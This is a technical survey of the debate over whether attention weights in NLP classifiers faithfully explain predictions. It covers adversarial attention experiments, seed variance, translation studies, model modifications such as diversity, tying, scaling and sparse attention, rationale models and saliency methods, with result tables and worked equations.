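Excluding a task because a model with equal attention weights does nearly as well is too strict. That baseline shows whether *some* model can manage without learned attention, not whether the trained model relies on its weights. Tutek and Šnajder imposed equal weights only after training, and their baseball-or-hockey classifier lost 9.8 points of F1. Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed them from the start and lost 0.8. A network trained with equal weights can learn to store its evidence so that it survives averaging, whereas one trained with attention may come to depend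 on it. The newsgroup task that Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded may therefore contain a model that relied on its attention weights.

### Variation between random seeds

A Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of 0.5 between two heatmaps means little without knowing how much heatmaps differ when nobody is trying to make them differ. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained eight models from different random seeds, which set the starting parameters, and compared their attention weights with those of the base model.

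Under ordinary retraining, the attention weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied widely on the diabetes task for patients without the diagnosis. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore find Jain and Wallace's very different weights for those patients less impressive.

If a new random seed changes the heatmap but not the prediction, the heatmap depends partly on the random initialisation. Jain and Wiegreffe list high variance between seeds as a possible reason not to treat attention as faithful. A defender can answer that two networks may reach the same prediction through different computations, each with a heatmap that is right about its own network. Comparing networks with one another cannot settle this, because it does not check any heatmap against the computation behind it.

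### A trained adversary

To meet their own objection about detached weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to imitate the base model's predictions while attending to different tokens. For each text, with subscript a for the adversary and b for the base model, training minimises

loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ‖α_b)

The first term is the total variation distance (TVD) between the two predictions. The second rewards the adversary for moving its attention weights away from the base model's, and λ sets how much that reward counts. With λ = 0, the adversary is trained only to match the base model's predictions. Unlike the per-text search, the adversary has to produce the attention weights for every text from one set of parameters.

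The table gives F1, average TVD and average JSD, in that order, for three settings. The middle column is for the adversary with the best F1 among those whose attention weights differ from the base model's by a JSD above 0.4.

| Task | Copying only (λ = 0) | Best F1 with JSD above 0.4 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.779 / 0.012 / 0.098 | 0.775 / 0.015 / 0.409 | 0.690 / 0.051 / 0.646 |
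| Anaemia | 0.936 / 0.008 / 0.056 | 0.942 / 0.017 / 0.481 | 0.938 / 0.030 / 0.576 |
| SST | 0.816 / 0.032 / 0.075 | 0.823 / 0.036 / 0.514 | 0.815 / 0.038 / 0.623 |
| IMDB | 0.906 / 0.011 / 0.043 | 0.906 / 0.014 / 0.405 | 0.905 / 0.022 / 0.615 |

TVD mostly does not rise as soon as JSD does, as it would if predictions depended closely on the weights. Compared with plain copying, pushing the JSD above 0.4 adds between 0.003 and 0.009 to the TVD, and F1 hardly changes. On IMDB, the JSD can reach 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, while adding only 0.011 to the TVD. On SST, the JSD can grow with almost no increase in TVD, and even the equal-weights model offers a better trade-off than the trained adversaries. The experiment largely supports Jain and Wallace on the point contested by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who acknowledge that most of their curves "lend support to the claim that attention scores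 are easily manipulable".

The effect is smaller when the alternative weights come from a trained adversary. The per-text search found weights that were further from the originals, and changed the prediction less, than those of any trained adversary. Wiegreffe and Pinter call the search's results a considerable exaggeration. In one IMDB example, "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the search put all the attention on one arbitrary word. The trained adversary's weights stayed closer to the originals, with several words above 0.1. All the models gave the text a positive score above 0.998.

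The results on the diabetes task are again different. At λ = 0.001 the adversary's F1 falls from 0.779 to 0.690, and for patients with the diagnosis the TVD starts to rise early. Jain and Wallace had also found these patients resistant to their search.

Later readers have drawn opposite lessons from the trained adversary. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, present it as a way to disprove the faithfulness of attention by counter-example. This requires assuming that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) summarises the result as evidence that the weights cannot change significantly without affecting performance, which is more favourable to attention than the figures above. But it adds that the experiment only works as a criticism of Jain and Wallace's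 method and does not measure faithfulness.

That last point seems right. The adversary is a different network with its own encoder, so each model's heatmap might describe that model's own computation well. Training the adversary answers the objection that no model produces such weights, but the experiment then no longer examines the model whose heatmap is in dispute.

### Attention weights as a guide for a word-level network

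The remaining test evaluates the weights outside the original model. Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the BiLSTM with a word-level network that, like Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, processes each word without access to its neighbours. They then imposed a fixed set of weights on this network for every text, in both training and testing. If the weights are higher on informative words, the network should predict well with them.

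They compared four sources of weights. The adversary is the one trained with λ = 0.001. The scores are again F1 on the positive class.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-level network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

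On all four tasks, the base model's weights work better in the word-level network than the weights that network learns itself, which work better than equal weights. The gain is large for diabetes and tiny for SST. The word-level network with the base model's weights also outperforms the full BiLSTM with equal weights, by 0.753 to 0.706 on diabetes.

The adversary's weights are usually poor guides. On both sets of film reviews they do worse than equal weights, and their score of 0.592 on SST is below the 0.67 a classifier would get by calling every sentence positive. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that these alternative weights are not equally good explanations, even though they lead to nearly the same predictions in the adversary itself.

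Anaemia is the outlier, with the adversary's weights scoring 0.932 and the base model's 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter point to the data set's surplus of positive cases and to the handful of telling words in positive records, which are hard for an adversary to avoid. They also note that the adversary's weights stayed closer to the base model's on anaemia, with a JSD of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 on the other data sets. That difference is small compared with the gap between the adversary's scores on anaemia (0.932) and IMDB (0.700), so the telling words probably explain more of the gap.

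### What a test scored by F1 measures

The equal-weights baseline and the guided network are both scored with F1, which depends on the true labels. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided labels to evaluate faithfulness, because such scores reward explanations that match what the model should have done.

Suppose a film critic underlines the decisive words in every review. Weights based on the underlining would probably guide a word-level network very well, even though they didn't come from a BiLSTM. If a BiLSTM had wrongly learned to treat "film" as a sign of a bad review, a faithful heatmap would highlight "film" and guide the network badly. Jain and colleagues had already found a case similar to the critic's in hospital notes, where weights from a logistic regression worked almost as well in a BiLSTM as its own.

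The adversary, for example, scores 0.905 on IMDB with its own attention weights, but the word-level network scores only 0.700 with the same weights. On SST, the scores are 0.815 and 0.592. The adversary uses these weights in its computation just as the base model uses its own. They work poorly in the word-level network because the adversary's encoder can move evidence from one position to another, and the word-level network has no such encoder. The low score shows that the weights do not fit the individual words, but it does not measure how well they describe the adversary.

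Attention weights that guide a word-level network well may also fail to explain the BiLSTM's own output. The BiLSTM computes its attention weights after reading the whole text, so it could in principle compute a negative label first and then put weight on "slow" instead of "lovely". Those weights would help the word-level network even if they had little effect on the BiLSTM's output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter interpret the guided network modestly, saying that the weights fulfil "a certain sense of explainability" and encode a measure of token importance that does not depend on the model. In their slides, they describe faithful explanation as understanding the correlation between inputs and output, and recommend guides for judging that correlation. The result supports the view that learned attention weights are not arbitrary and carry information about which words predict the label. However, an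 F1 score cannot establish whether the weights accurately reflect what the BiLSTM computed.

Researchers still use task error to judge explanations, sometimes with a better-targeted test. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) studies a detector of fake speech that attends to the 13 layers of a pretrained speech model. The test removes one layer at a time from the attention path and measures how much the detector's error rate rises. For replayed recordings, the rise correlates with the attention weights at 0.62, and the study accepts the attention map as an explanation. For synthetic speech, the map looks just as stable and sharply defined but does not show what the classifier depends on. The test bears on faithfulness because it changes the detector itself. However, measuring error against the true labels still distorts the result, because removing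 a layer could reverse many decisions without raising the error rate if it corrected as many mistakes as it caused.

### Paired texts and translation

The experiments so far mostly concern models that label a single text. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argue that this choice of task explains the negative findings. In a single-text model, they say, attention is only a gate, a component that multiplies a signal by a factor computed from the signal itself:

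h(X) = f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X))

Here ⊙ stands for element-by-element multiplication. Additive attention takes this form if f leaves the hidden vectors unchanged, g computes the attention scores, and a softmax replaces σ. The reduction fails when the weights also depend on something else, such as a question about the text or the words a translation model has already produced. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention weights do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction in single-text models, but do in the other two kinds of task.

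They tested this by altering the weights in all three kinds of task. The table shows the change in accuracy, or in BLEU for translation, for models with additive attention.

| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights from training onwards | Equal weights at test time only | Shuffled at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
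| Business or world news | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp ratings | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Entailment (MultiNLI) | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN questions | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| Translation (News Commentary) | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

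The contrast is very large, and it appeared again when Vashishth and colleagues repeated Serrano and Smith's single-erasure test. Single texts gave the same result as before, but in the other tasks erasing the top item changed the output substantially more than erasing a random one. In models built on self-attention, in which every token attends to the others, shuffling the weights hurt performance on all three kinds of task, including single texts.

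The gate argument is less convincing than these numbers, because a gate still matters if it decides how much of each hidden vector gets through. In the table, single-text models on IMDB and Yelp lose 5 to 8 points when their attention weights change after training, so they use those weights to some extent.

The design of the paired-text models explains much of the drop on entailment. These models pass the output layer only a weighted average of the hidden vectors of one sentence, the premise. The other sentence, the hypothesis, affects only the attention weights. With equal weights, the output layer therefore receives no information about the hypothesis, and accuracy falls to 33.9% on SNLI and 34.5% on MultiNLI, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. Jain and Wallace's models for question answering and entailment have the same structure.

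These models need the attention weights because the second text can influence the answer only through them. This does not show that the words with the highest weights are the reason for the answer. A model could use the pattern of weights to encode the second text, and it would fail just as badly without that pattern.

In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) altered the attention for one output word at a time in a German–English translation model and left the rest of the translation as it was. For each word, they tried shuffling the weights, making them equal, and removing the largest. At least one of these changes left the word the same for 68% of function words, such as "the" and "of", but for only 21% of content words. The overall figure was about 53% of output words, and trying more changes could only have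 raised it.

In one sentence, the model translates "verfügbar" as "accessible" with most of its attention on "verfügbar". It still produces "accessible" when "verfügbar" receives no attention and "alle" ("everyone") receives the most. The model also still produced the end-of-sentence marker in 94% of cases when its attention was changed, so attention does little to explain why a translation stops too early. Moradi and colleagues suggest that function words depend more on the translation so far than on the source sentence.

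These results are compatible with the sharp drop in BLEU. Vashishth and colleagues changed the weights at every step, so an early mistake could cause errors in later words, and BLEU falls when content words are missing. Attention in translation looks like a reasonable candidate for explaining content words but a poor one for other words. Together, the two studies suggest that the condition for using attention as an explanation has to be more specific than the type of task.

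### The joint talk of 2023

In December 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe, who were first authors on the two opposing papers, gave a joint talk at the Big Picture Workshop. The organisers had asked researchers with conflicting results to reconcile them, according to NLP News' *The Big Picture of AI Research*. One of the pair's slides was titled "We agreed on many things". Both had wanted faithful explanations of individual predictions, and both had found adversarial attention weights, though with different degrees of success. They now agreed that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the data set and the model, and that different valid experiments can lead to different views.

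They agree that attention in LSTM networks, including the BiLSTM, can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, and that researchers must evaluate faithfulness and plausibility separately. Since no one has a true explanation to compare against, researchers have to persuade their audience that they are testing for the right properties. This difficulty has outlasted the models in the dispute, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes faithfulness as "an open validation problem".

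In the talk, Jain and Wiegreffe gave two interpretations of one of the trained adversary's curves, but no threshold for deciding between them. In the first, the prediction changes quickly as the weights diverge, which supports attention as an explanation. In the second, the changes are small in absolute terms and the variation between random seeds is large, which does not support it. By then the two had also worked together on a different approach, a model that uses attention to select part of the text as the explanation and then classifies the text from that selection.

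## The case for changing the model or using another explanation method

The classifiers in the 2019 dispute were trained only to predict labels. Nothing in that training made their attention weights reflect how they computed a prediction, so some researchers see little point in attacking or defending those weights as explanations. They would rather change the model so that its weights explain more, or ignore attention and use a method designed to attribute an output to input words.

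A changed model's heatmaps explain only that model's predictions. If a hospital already uses an ordinary classifier, retraining produces a second classifier, whose heatmaps do not describe the first. The hospital would have to switch classifiers, so it matters whether the second predicts as well as the first.

### Keeping the hidden vectors distinct

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, blame the similarity of the hidden vectors. They measure it by conicity, the average cosine between each hidden vector and the mean h̄ of all the hidden vectors in the text:

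conicity = (1/T) Σₜ cos(hₜ, h̄)

A conicity of 1 means that all the vectors point in the same direction. In ordinary LSTMs, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across 14 data sets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for randomly oriented vectors. When conicity is high, very different attention weights produce nearly the same pooled vector.

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two remedies. Their orthogonal LSTM removes from each new hidden vector ĥₜ whatever it shares with the sum mₜ of the earlier ones:

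hₜ = ĥₜ − [(ĥₜ·mₜ) / (mₜ·mₜ)] mₜ

Suppose that in "slow lovely film", the hidden vector for "slow" is (1, 2) and the unadjusted vector for "lovely" is (2, 3) because it also carries the signal of "slow". With w = (1, −1), both words have a token score of −1. The formula subtracts 1.6·(1, 2) from the vector for "lovely" and leaves (0.4, −0.2), which has a token score of 0.6, so "lovely" now counts as positive.

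The diversity LSTM is less strict. It keeps the ordinary network and adds λ · conicity to the training loss, with λ between 0.1 and 0.5, so the hidden states can remain somewhat similar where the task requires it.

The erasure test removes hidden vectors in order of attention, and both models usually changed their decision much sooner than the ordinary LSTM did. Shuffling the attention weights also changed both models' outputs significantly, but barely affected the ordinary LSTM on several data sets. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the Pearson correlation between attention weights and gradients.

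| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, diversity | Accuracy, orthogonal | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | 81.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 89.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Anaemia | 88.5 | 90.1 | 90.2 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Diabetes | 92.3 | 92.0 | 87.1 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 78.2 | 77.0 | 76.5 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
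| bAbI, two supporting facts | 40.1 | 40.2 | 56.1 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| CNN questions | 63.1 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The diversity LSTM was less accurate than the ordinary one on 9 of the 14 data sets, by less than 3 points except on the CNN questions. Accuracy and correlation both rose on anaemia and the bAbI stories, and both fell on SNLI. On SST, a network that reads each word without context scored 80.1, so a developer who wants readable weights there could drop the recurrent encoder without losing more accuracy than the diversity LSTM does.

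The shuffling result is weaker evidence than it looks. Training penalised similar hidden vectors, and shuffling has a larger effect when the vectors differ, whatever they represent. Distinct vectors also don't have to represent their own words, because the LSTM's memory still carries information forward. The vector for "film" could record "slow" in a new direction. The correlation with gradients is more informative because gradients measure how the output depends on the words themselves. Punctuation also makes up 11.0% of the tokens in Yelp reviews, but it received 28.6% of the ordinary LSTM's attention and 3.1% of the diversity LSTM's.

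### Tying hidden vectors to their words

Tutek and Šnajder address the link between a hidden vector and its own word directly. Let uₜ be the word's embedding, the vector that represents it at the encoder's input. They add a penalty to the training loss of a BiLSTM:

penalty = (δ/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − uₜ‖²

The larger δ is, the closer each hidden vector must stay to its embedding, and the less information it can hold from other words. The table compares the ordinary and tied models, both with additive attention.

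| Task | F1, ordinary | F1, tied | Loss when shuffled, ordinary | Loss when shuffled, tied | Mean probability from single hidden vectors, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | 84.2 | 83.5 | 5.0 | 18.0 | 0.586 |
| Business or world news | 95.9 | 95.0 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 0.615 |
| Baseball or hockey | 90.9 | 91.4 | 14.1 | 43.2 | 0.577 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 88.3 | 87.1 | 13.4 | 43.3 | 0.533 |
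| Anaemia | 92.4 | 91.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 0.531 |

Tying lowered F1 by about 1 point on four tasks and raised it by half a point on the fifth. It also made the predictions depend much more on the attention weights, because neutral words moved back towards 0.5, leaving fewer positions from which the model could make a confident prediction. On the news articles, tying lowered the probability in the last column from 0.887 to 0.615.

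Tutek and Šnajder appended each word's embedding to its hidden vector so that the output layer had access to the word, but replacing the attention weights with equal ones still hurt performance about as little as before on four of the five tasks. The model may have made little use of the embeddings because training did not reward using them. Training the encoder to predict masked words as a second task worked better, though F1 on the anaemia task fell by 2.7 points.

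Tutek and Šnajder regard this sensitivity as a sign of interpretability because fewer alternative heatmaps fit each prediction. This addresses Jain and Wallace's objection about substitute weights, but it does not confirm that the remaining heatmap is right, and Tutek and Šnajder call their methods "by no means foolproof". The sensitivity may also weaken in deeper networks. In a preliminary test on IMDB, equal weights lowered the tied model's F1 by 56.2 points with one recurrent layer but by only 7.6 with three.

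### Scaling each word for the task

A third modification leaves the encoder alone. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, learn a number r(x) for each word x in the vocabulary. It is the same wherever the word occurs, and it multiplies the word's contribution to the pooled vector:

z = Σₜ αₜ r(xₜ) hₜ

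In the simplest version, r(x) is a learned scalar multiplied by the sum of the elements of the word's embedding. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested the method with five encoders on five data sets by deleting words from the input and rerunning the whole model. These are the averages for additive attention with the simplest scaling.

| Words ranked by | Decision flips from deleting the top word, ordinary | Same, scaled | Share of words deleted before a flip, ordinary | Same, scaled |
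|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4% | 7.3% | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gradient with respect to the weight | 8.2% | 10.2% | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Weight × gradient | 11.7% | 14.0% | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Scaling helped the rankings that use gradients far more than it helped the raw weights, which became slightly worse at picking the single most important word. This is because scaling multiplies hₜ by αₜr(xₜ), so a heatmap of αₜ alone omits r(xₜ). A word with a large weight contributes little if r(xₜ) is near zero, and its contribution reverses direction if r(xₜ) is negative. With a linear output layer, the gradient includes r(xₜ), so multiplying the gradient by the weight recovers much of what the heatmap omits.

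Predictive performance stayed about the same. With an LSTM and additive attention, the simplest scaling raised macro-F1 on SST from 0.75 to 0.79 and lowered it on anaemia from 0.89 to 0.87. With BERT, a pretrained transformer, it lowered the SST score from 0.90 to 0.88.

### Sparse attention

A heatmap with three dark words and exact zeros elsewhere is easier to read than one with faint shading everywhere. Sparsemax can produce exact zeros, which softmax cannot. It replaces the vector of attention scores with the nearest vector of non-negative numbers that sum to one, which often contains many zeros.

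*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether sparse attention weights identify the influential words. The table gives Kendall's correlation between attention and gradient importance for the input words and for the hidden vectors.

| Encoder and task | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Hidden vectors, softmax | Hidden vectors, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
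| BiLSTM, IMDB | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, baseball or hockey | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, baseball or hockey | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Sparse weights usually matched the important hidden vectors better, but they did not generally match the important words better. The better match with hidden vectors is partly automatic, because a vector with zero weight adds nothing to the pooled vector. Meister and colleagues suggest that sparsity may encourage the encoder to spread information differently across the vectors. For instance, if the vector for "film" carries the information from "slow" and receives all the attention, the heatmap shows zero for "slow", even though that word mattered to the prediction.

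Meister and colleagues conclude that sparsity may make attention less faithful. The IMDB results support this, but the BiLSTM on SST is a clear exception, and they note that Treviso and Martins (2020) found sparsity helpful with a different measure. Their argument that more sparsity spreads importance more widely over the words is doubtful. They infer this from negative correlations between the sparsity setting and how widely importance is spread, but by their own definition a higher setting means sparser attention, so the negative sign implies the opposite. They also report accuracy only for baseline models, so the effect of sparsity on accuracy is unknown.

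Sparsity has since returned in a form that restricts the mixing itself. In a transformer, tokens exchange information only through attention heads, components that each compute their own set of weights in every layer. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, give each head a gate for every pair of tokens. The gate is open (1) or closed (0), and the model learns the probability that it opens. Further training then solves

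minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to prediction loss ≤ τ

where τ is a limit close to the original model's loss. The pressure towards sparsity eases whenever the loss exceeds τ and grows when there is room to spare.

In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the connections between tokens remained active, and the target loss was 3.50, up from the original model's 3.48. In OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, 0.44% remained active, and the target loss was 2.29, up from 2.25. Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. To find the parts responsible for a behaviour, Draye and colleagues replaced components' activations with those from an altered prompt and searched for the smallest set of components that preserved 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections.

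These results do not contradict those of Meister and colleagues. A BiLSTM with sparse attention can still mix words freely before the attention layer, whereas gates in every layer of a transformer limit that mixing too. The outcomes also differ, because a small circuit is easier to study but does not rank input words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for reverse-engineering neural networks, says this kind of training makes attention patterns interpretable and lists the need to fine-tune an already trained model as its drawback.

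### Classifying from selected text

Instead of making the weights more informative, a developer can prevent the classifier from seeing anything outside the explanation. This is the approach on which Jain and Wiegreffe worked together after their dispute. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, use three components:

1. A support model reads the full text and learns to predict the label. Its attention weights or gradients give every word an importance score.
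2. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, up to a fixed length.
3. A separate classifier learns to predict the label from the extracted text alone.

The importance scores do not need to be faithful to the support model, because the final classifier receives only the selected passage, however it was chosen. The table gives each method's macro-F1 with either single words or continuous passages, whichever scored higher. The end-to-end column is for an earlier design by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), which trains the selector and classifier together.

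| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Selected by attention | Selected by gradients | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Results of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Longer film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Questions about passages | 20% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

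The guarantee lowers scores by 1 to 9 points when attention is used to select the words. The drop is largest on SST, where sentences average 17 words and the classifier receives only three or four of those words. Separate training also made the results more stable across random seeds. Scores on SST ranged from 0.80 to 0.82 with separate training and selection by attention, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 with end-to-end training.

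Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot readily explain why the extractor chose a passage or how the classifier used it. This can make the guarantee that the classifier used only the highlighted text nearly useless. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) describes a selector that first decides on the label, then passes on the first word of a text if the label is positive and the first two if it is negative. The classifier only needs to count the words. Given "slow lovely film", it would receive "slow lovely" and correctly answer "negative". A reader would see exactly which words the classifier used but misunderstand how it used them.

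In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation and point out that the usual definition of faithfulness does not exclude it. Such a code can arise unintentionally when the selector and classifier are trained together. The three-part design reduces the risk because the final classifier's errors never adjust the selector, and a fixed length keeps the number of selected words from revealing the label. Some risk remains because the support model has read the whole text and learned to predict the label, so the choice of words could still reveal its prediction.

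*This Reads Like That* (2023) describes a remedy proposed by Jacovi and Goldberg, in which the model classifies the full text first, then selects words until the selection alone gives the same prediction. This checks that the selected words are sufficient but gives up the guarantee that the original prediction used nothing else. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, keep the selector first and inject noise between it and the classifier during training, which discourages implausible selections. They report sizeable gains in both accuracy and plausibility, with faithfulness the same or better.

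### Training on people's reasons

Developers can also train attention to match words that people have marked as reasons for a label. According to Bibal and colleagues, several studies found that this also improves predictive performance. The training may improve faithfulness as well as plausibility. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), attention trained on a few human annotations agreed better with the words the model relied on. Without that training, attention sometimes fell on the annotated words less often than it would by chance.

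This works only if the model uses the trained weights in its own computation. *Learning to Explain* (2026) instead trains a method to turn a transformer's attention patterns into word scores that match human annotations. A close match shows that the method has learned what people find convincing, which could differ from what the transformer computed.

Researchers now use similar training for explanations that language models write in words. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies an influential word for each prediction, builds an explanation around it, and trains models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on these explanations. The researchers call the explanations "pseudo-faithful" because no fully faithful ones are available to copy.

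### Saliency methods instead of attention

These changes to the model would be unnecessary if another method could explain an ordinary model. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, observe that the goal of most papers in the debate is to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the implied user is a model developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. They see no good argument for using attention instead of input saliency methods, which were designed for that purpose.

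They distinguish sensitivity, how much the output would change if an input changed, from saliency, how much the input contributed to this particular output. A gradient measures sensitivity. Multiplying it by the input gives a measure of saliency:

saliency of word t = (∂f/∂uₜ) · uₜ

where f is the model's output for the class in question. The difference is visible in the original "slow lovely film" example, where each hidden vector can stand in for its word. With the attention weights held fixed, the gradient of the logit with respect to hₜ is αₜw, which has the same size for "lovely" and "film". Multiplying by hₜ gives αₜsₜ, the word's contribution to the logit, which is 0.1 for "lovely" and 0 for "film".

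In a full model, the calculation continues through the encoder to the word embeddings, so it includes the mixing that attention weights don't reflect. Gradients can be close to zero when a model fits its data well. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between a neutral baseline, such as all zeros, and the real input, then multiplying that average by the input minus the baseline. Saliency methods also include leave-one-out scores and methods that pass the output score backwards through the layers by fixed rules.

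Convenience doesn't justify using attention as an explanation, since Bastings and Filippova point out that a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network. They also find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients instead.

Bibal and colleagues give two replies. The first is that models already learn attention to improve performance, so it would be useful if the same weights could explain the output without an additional tool. That would be a benefit if attention were faithful, but it is not evidence that attention is faithful. The second is that the debate has led to new methods that bring attention closer to explanation. This reply depends on results such as those of Chrysostomou and Aletras, who compared their best ranking with three saliency methods. Their ranking needed fewer deletions to change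 the decision in 40 of 50 comparisons. For IMDB reviews with BERT and additive attention, it required deleting 7% of the words, against 43% for integrated gradients.

That comparison favours attention less than it seems, because the saliency methods were applied to ordinary models and the attention-based ranking to scaled ones. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that the saliency methods also usually needed fewer deletions on scaled models, so part of the attention-based ranking's advantage comes from scaling the model. Their best-performing ranking also multiplies attention by a gradient, which makes it close to a saliency method.

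A better reason for caution is that saliency methods also have faults. Bibal and colleagues cite work in which these methods gave misleading results. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some are unreliable and endorse none in particular. They add that a list of word scores can hardly explain why a deep network made a prediction, because it does not show how the words interacted.

More recent work combines the two approaches. *There is More to Attention* (2025) statistically filters the attention maps of image models and combines them across layers, aiming for both faithfulness and plausibility. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) uses attention weights to calculate Shapley values, which divide a total among inputs by each one's average contribution when added to different combinations of the others. The paper justifies using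 attention weights in an explanation when the goal is "architectural faithfulness", which is narrower than finding the words that caused an output.

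## What the output layer allows these tests to show

Researchers on both sides of the debate change a model's attention weights and record how its output changes. The size of that change depends partly on the output layer. With two classes, this layer reduces the pooled vector to a single logit, which a sigmoid converts to a probability. If that probability is already close to 0 or 1, most changes in the logit barely affect it. A small change in the output can therefore mean that the pooled vector barely changed, that it changed in a way that didn't affect the logit, or that the logit changed but the probability hardly moved.

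### How many heatmaps fit one output

Wiegreffe and Pinter's remark about 179 weights and a single output number can be restated as a count. The count follows from the equations of the standard classifier and is not an experimental result.

Keep the hidden vectors fixed and suppose the output layer is linear. With two classes, a set of weights gives exactly the original output if it satisfies two equations, where L is the original logit:

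Σₜ αₜ = 1 and Σₜ αₜsₜ = L

T weights can vary in T dimensions, and each equation removes at most one of them, so at least T − 2 remain. With C classes, a softmax output depends only on the differences between the logits, and C − 1 of these are independent. The model computes them all from a pooled vector of m numbers, so they impose at most min(C − 1, m) conditions. The weightings that give the same output therefore form a set of dimension at least

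T − 1 − min(C − 1, m)

whenever this number is positive. Weights cannot be negative, but softmax makes every original weight greater than zero, which leaves room for small changes in each of these directions.

The table applies the formula to average text lengths from Jain and Wallace (the first four rows) and Serrano and Smith (the rest).

| Task | Items sharing the attention (T) | Classes (C) | Minimum dimension |
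|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | 19 words | 2 | 17 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 179 words | 2 | 177 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 words | 2 | 1,856 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 14 words | 3 | 11 |
| Yelp ratings | 125 words | 5 | 120 |
| Yahoo topics | 104 words | 10 | 94 |
| Yelp ratings | 7 sentences | 5 | 2 |
| Yahoo topics | 6 sentences | 10 | none guaranteed |

For an average IMDB review, a researcher could vary the weights in 177 independent directions without changing the output. Alternative heatmaps are therefore unsurprising, but the number of directions does not show how different they can look. In "slow lovely film", with token scores of −1, 1 and 0, the formula gives one direction. The weightings that keep the logit at −0.7 range from (0.70, 0, 0.30) to (0.85, 0.15, 0). All of them give "slow" at least 70% of the attention, and their Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) from the original weights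 never exceeds 0.06.

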